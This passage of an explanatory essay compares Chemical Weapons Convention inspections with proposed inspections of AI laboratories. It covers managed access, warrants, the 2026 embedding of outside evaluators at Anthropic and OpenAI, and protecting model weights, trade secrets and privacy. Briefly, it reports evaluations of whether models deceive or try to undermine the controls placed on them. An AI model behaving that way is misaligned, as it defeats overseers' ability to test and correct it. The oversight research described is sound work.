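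The convention exempts a laboratory from declaring Schedule 1 chemicals made for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes if it makes less than 100 grams of them a year. A university that makes more must declare its work and accept inspections, just as a drug company must.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover declared sites, so they would not have found Aum Shinrikyo's sarin factory, which the group would never have declared. A factory that handles Schedule 2 chemicals normally gets at least 48 hours' notice. A member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In the convention's first 25 years no state requested one, perhaps because it amounts to a public accusation.

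#### Managed access and warrants

Under the convention's rules on managed access, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn a company's other recipes. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

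In the United States, the implementing law of 1998 requires officials to ask for the owner's consent before an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which a judge issues once officials show that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Another country's suspicions might not meet that standard, although the convention lets states take account of their constitutional limits on searches.

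Congress added two limits that are harder to reconcile with the convention. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. A similar presidential veto in an AI law could exempt any developer with enough military contracts. Other countries could copy the veto to protect their own laboratories.

#### Where the comparison fails

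Quantity thresholds, declarations, routine visits and a warrant when the owner refuses would transfer well to AI. Managed access is harder to transfer. In a chemical plant, the secrets are usually separate from what inspectors are looking for, so a company can cover a control panel and still let them take a sample. In an AI laboratory, the weights are both the most valuable secret and what inspectors need to test.

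Tests of AI models are also less conclusive than chemical tests. A chemist can often tell whether a sample contains sarin, but a tester who fails to make a model write a dangerous virus may only have prompted it poorly. Sarin also leaves traces in the soil, as the Japanese police found, while a developer can delete a model or move it to another country in hours. An AI inspector would therefore depend much more on the developer's own logs.

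### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed his company to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

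The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by failing to keep its promise to have an auditor by 31 December. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

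A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

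| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may redact only certain categories | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |

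The details about METR come from UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The details about Apollo come from its announcement and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

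Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI may have met its commitment under the accord but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. He quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

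Independence is a concern at Anthropic too. It pays the consultancy Accenture to be another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. METR also lacks the legal authority of bank examiners and depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

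By early December, two of the accord's six signatories had announced agreements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and METR had started at Anthropic. These arrangements may still produce better information than most governments can now demand, but they do not cover a university, church or start-up that has made no such promise.

### Protecting what inspectors can see

Stolen weights would be the most serious result of a badly run inspection. Testing on the developer's own machines avoids making a second copy of the weights, and a limit on outgoing data makes theft slower. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If inspectors could send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 1,000 days, though a day's test results would easily fit within the limit. Inspectors' accounts still give attackers another way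 in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

A data limit does not protect trade secrets, because a valuable training method may fit on one page. The law can restrict access to a few named people and require them to wait before joining a competitor, but they would still remember what they read. Long waiting periods would also discourage some of the few qualified experts from taking the job.

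Letting inspectors take away only totals protects users' conversations and works for questions such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It works badly for rare events, because an inspector who wants to know why a model helped one person plan an attack has to read that conversation.

Staff also have privacy interests. Their messages may mention illnesses, pay disputes or opinions of their managers, as well as safety tests that somebody ignored. An independent reviewer could remove personal material before inspectors read the rest, but might also remove a remark that inspectors needed. In interviews, an engineer may say little if the employer knows about every conversation, so an inspection law should allow confidential interviews and punish retaliation. Even then, managers of a small team may guess who spoke.

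Officials could also use inspections to punish a company that criticised the government. Court review and a published schedule of visits make this harder, as does precompliance review of demands for records. The American chemical-weapons law also keeps employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies off the inspection teams, so a visit is less likely to become a search for unrelated violations. These safeguards do not fully prevent selective enforcement, because a judge can examine the reasons officials give for inspecting one company but may never learn that they ignored the same conduct at another.

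Access logs help with most of these risks because they show who opened which file and when. They can also spoil an evaluation by showing the developer what inspectors are looking for. The European Commission can prevent this by having logging switched off, but that also removes the evidence a developer would need if an official copied something improperly.

Keeping two separate logs would reduce the conflict. The developer could see in real time which accounts were connected and how much data they sent out, but not what they asked. An independent body, such as a court, could hold the full record of queries and open it only in a dispute. Inspectors would still have to trust that body, and the developer could not spot an improper query in time to prevent harm. A developer that controls the hardware might also find ways to monitor the model's activity without any official log.
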